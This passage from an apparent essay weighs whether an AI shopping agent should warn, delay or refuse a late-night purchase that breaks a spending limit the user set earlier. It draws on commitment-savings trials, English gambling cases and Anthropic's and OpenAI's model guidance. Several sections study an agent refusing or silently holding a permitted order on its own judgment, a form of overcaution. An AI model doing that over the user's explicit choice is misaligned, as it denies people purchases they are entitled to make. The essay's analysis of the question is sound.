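A right to cancel afterwards seems to help less than a delay before the order is placed. Sovern (2014) surveyed American businesses that must offer customers a cooling-off period and found that customers seldom used it. Some may have been happy with what they bought, but cancelling also takes effort, whereas a user can abandon a delayed order by doing nothing.

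None of these studies involved an AI agent. An agent could time its interventions better than a fixed delay, or users could learn to dismiss its questions without reading them.

### Rules that people choose to be bound by

A user who expects to give in at midnight can try to restrict their choices in advance. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a commitment device of this kind with a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount the client had picked. The account paid no extra interest, so the lock was its only attraction, and 202 clients (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among all the clients offered the account, including those who declined it, than in the control group. The bank released the money early in documented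 emergencies, such as a hospital stay.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up. Smokers who received the offer were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not, and the difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months. If the offer helped only those who accepted, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

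Schwartz, Mochon and colleagues (2014) tested precommitment in grocery shopping in *Healthier by Precommitment*. Households that already received a 25% discount on healthy food could agree to lose it in any month in which they failed to raise healthy food's share of their shopping by five percentage points. Of these households, 36% agreed, and healthy food's share of their shopping rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points over six months. Households that declined showed no such increase.

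Offering people a lock can therefore help even if most turn it down, but people do not always choose the right one. In *When Commitment Fails*, a later Philippine study, clients promised to save in regular instalments and set their own penalty for missing them. Savings rose substantially on average, yet 55% of clients broke the contract, apparently because many had set penalties too small to keep them saving. J-PAL (2021), a research network that runs such trials, reviewed 12 evaluations of 21 commitment savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

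A clothing limit that the user can lift with a face scan resembles those small penalties. British online gambling rules offer a stronger model. A customer can lower a deposit limit at once, but an increase takes effect only after at least 24 hours and a second confirmation. If the clothing limit worked the same way, most midnight impulses would pass before the limit rose, and the user could still raise it by the following night.

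The low uptake is also a reason not to treat every limit as binding. A user who says "Keep clothing under $100 a month" may only want a reminder. When the user sets the limit in January, the agent could ask whether it should warn them about a breach, make them wait a day or refuse the purchase, and then follow that answer if they try to exceed the limit in March.

### When a firm breaks its promise to enforce a rule

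*Calvert v William Hill*, in which a bookmaker failed to enforce the bar a greyhound trainer had asked for, shows that a company's responsibility for a lock begins when it promises one to a customer. William Hill knew that Calvert was a problem gambler, but according to WLR Daily's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008), the High Court did not hold it liable on that ground. Its duty came only from its promise to bar him, which it broke because of what Litigation Letter's *Gambling debts* describes as a failure in its internal systems.

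According to WLR Daily, the Court of Appeal read that promise as covering only Calvert's telephone bets with William Hill, not all his gambling, which is partly why he recovered nothing. William Hill had also failed to enforce an earlier bar, but that time Calvert ended up £7,000 ahead and made no claim.

English courts have since declined to extend the duty to customers who never asked to be barred. One of them, Mr Gibson, lost about £1.48 million on the Betfair exchange over ten years and said he was a problem gambler. The High Court dismissed his claim, according to CMS's *High Court dismisses claim against Betfair*. Clifford Chance (2025) reads the case as confirming that operators must intervene only when they know, or ought to know, about a customer's gambling problem.

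A provider that offers to block purchases therefore takes on a greater obligation than one that offers reminders. If the block fails, a user who could have made the purchase elsewhere may get no damages, so the contract could set a fixed payment for the failure, such as the cost of returning anything the agent bought despite the block.

A lock also works better if it covers every seller. Britain has a national scheme, GAMSTOP, that lets people bar themselves from all licensed online gambling companies. The bank Monzo lets customers block gambling payments on their cards, and makes them talk to its staff and wait 48 hours to lift the block. A card or digital wallet could apply the clothing limit in the same way, whichever agent or browser the user used.

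### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Both companies want a model to notice when a user is likely to regret a choice, say so and let the user decide, although they explain this differently.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in *Claude's Constitution*, ask Anthropic's model, Claude, to consider what users want immediately, the goals behind the request, their unstated standards, their autonomy and their wellbeing. When these conflict, Claude has to weigh them using judgment rather than a fixed ranking. In an example about autonomy, Claude may object to how a user wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it the user's way. Wellbeing includes the user's long-term flourishing, though Claude should attend to it "without being paternalistic".

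The passage on relying on Claude comes closest to addressing the January rule. Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as having Claude write code the user has no wish to learn to write, but they want Claude to act differently if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. By analogy, a user who has said they want to spend less has changed what counts as help. But Askell and colleagues also list lecturing, condescension and needless check-ins on simple tasks as faults. An agent following this guidance would probably mention the limit once, briefly, and buy the jacket if the user confirmed.

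OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on ranked rules. A developer's instructions outrank a user's, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level. The January rule and the midnight order both come from the user, so the order replaces the rule if it contradicts it. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating earlier context as relevant and consider how much time has passed. That leaves the agent some room to ask whether the user remembers the limit.

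The ranking makes it hard for users to bind themselves to a rule. Someone who writes "Refuse even if I insist" can cancel the instruction by insisting. A developer could prevent this by copying the user's rule into the developer's instructions, which the user cannot override, and waiting 24 hours before changing them.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made".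 An agent that silently held the jacket order because it predicted regret would be treating its prediction that way.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the new rules on memory, a preference the model has inferred may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. A dislike of late-night purchases, inferred from the user's returns, would therefore not justify refusing to buy the jacket. The rule does not cover the January limit, because the user stated it. The model should also not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, so buying one $130 jacket would not cancel the limit for April.

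For unclear or costly actions, the model should state its assumption or ask. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays bills automatically checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers so obvious that they teach little about difficult cases. This seems to be one of them, since nearly everyone would want to hear about possible fraud. An agent needs more guidance when the price is right, the shop is honest and the only reason to hesitate is something the user said in January.

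These documents describe what the companies want. Both companies admit that their models do not always behave this way.

### The charge of paternalism

Cass Sunstein argues for a more active agent in *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), which proposes software that helps consumers overcome poor information and their own biases. It could take account of "internalities", the costs people impose on their future selves, such as the $30 loss on the jacket. Sunstein would preserve much freedom of choice, because people care about different things. He also warns that self-interested companies could use the same technology to exploit consumers, and that an AI system may have its own biases.

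Even well-meaning designers may misjudge what other people want. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) had some participants decide which options others could choose from. The options were sums of money paid at earlier or later dates. These participants often removed the impatient options, even when they could have given advice instead, and they believed they were helping.

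Two details make the result more troubling. They removed impatient options even when every payment lay in the future, so present bias could not have been the reason. They also behaved as if they wanted others to live up to the ideals they held for themselves, and were not mainly removing temptations that they had trouble resisting.

The participants were not designing shopping agents, but a designer who admires thrift could easily make the same mistake, see the January user as the real one, and so overestimate p. If the true figure is 0.1 and the agent acts as though it were 0.3, refusing costs users about $5 per order on average compared with obeying. Designers could reduce this risk by estimating p from what users later say they regret. They could also let users choose how firmly the agent holds them to a limit, since someone who asks for a 24-hour wait is imposing their own ideal rather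 than the designer's.

A practical objection to refusal is that the user can go elsewhere. If half of the users an agent refuses buy the jacket in a browser, the agent prevents only half of the regretted purchases and annoys every user it refuses. These users may also switch permanently to a more compliant agent. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* gives developers broad freedom partly because OpenAI expects those who restrict users too much to lose out in the market.

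Competition of this kind protects people from meddling software, but it also penalises an agent whose resistance they would later have been grateful for. Which agent people prefer depends largely on when they choose. A compliant agent looks better at midnight, but someone setting up an agent on a calm afternoon might prefer a strict one. Between 11% and 36% of people in the commitment experiments accepted a lock, which suggests that strict agents could attract a substantial minority. A strict agent can also help even if users can evade it, because installing a rival and connecting a card takes several minutes, which may be long enough for some impulses to pass.

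### Compulsive buying

Some people keep buying things despite serious debt, distress or repeated attempts to stop. *The prevalence of compulsive buying* (Maraz, Griffiths and Demetrovics, 2016) pooled surveys from several countries and estimated that about 5% of adults meet common criteria for the problem.

For these users p may be high at any hour, and asking may change nothing because the urge is still there in the morning. If no answer is reliable, the agent has to choose between obeying and refusing, and refusing looks better at a much lower p. The case for refusal is strongest here, but these users are also the most likely to find another seller, as Calvert probably would have.

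An agent would also have trouble identifying compulsive buyers. Suppose a provider's software correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If 50 of 1,000 users were compulsive buyers, it would flag 40 of them and 95 other people, so about seven in ten flags would be wrong. Blocking purchases based on these flags would insult many people who just enjoy buying clothes.

An agent can make better use of the pattern by telling the user, for example, that they have bought clothes on 19 of the last 30 nights and returned most of them. It can then offer a purchase lock or information about getting help. If the user says they have a problem and asks to be stopped, the provider has much better grounds to refuse later orders. The provider should then make the lock slow to lift and apply it to every shop it can reach.

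A provider that ignores such a pattern may also be taking a legal risk. Gambling and shopping have different rules, and no English court has applied *Calvert* or the Betfair case to a shopping agent. But if a court ever asked what a provider ought to have known, a company with years of a user's orders, returns and late-night messages would find it hard to argue that it was unaware of the pattern.

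### Shared accounts

When a couple shares a card and an agent, one partner might set a $100 spending limit in January and the other might tell the agent in March to buy a jacket that costs more. Neither has changed their mind, so there is little reason for the agent to treat the later instruction as replacing the earlier one. Doing so would let whichever partner spoke last overrule the other.

In a follow-up to the Philippine savings experiment, married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when the bank offered them a locked account in their own name, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*. The lock may have protected their plans from their husbands as well as from their own impulses. If a husband could have unlocked the account by asking the bank, it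 would have been much less useful to them.

But a lock can also let one person control another. A partner who can cap the other's clothing budget through a shared agent, and read every order, has considerable power over them. A provider could let each person restrict their own spending freely but require both to agree before setting or raising a limit on joint money. The agent would then have to identify who is typing, which it can't do from a shared login but might be able to do with a face scan at payment.

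Even an honest reminder can do harm if someone other than the user sees it. KIberblick describes OpenAI's example of a user who has told the model that she is pregnant and later asks for help with a message to colleagues, which must not mention the pregnancy. Similarly, "This would be your third late-night order this month" is useful to the person who placed the other two, but if their partner is holding the phone, the agent has disclosed purchases that the user may have had good reason to keep private.
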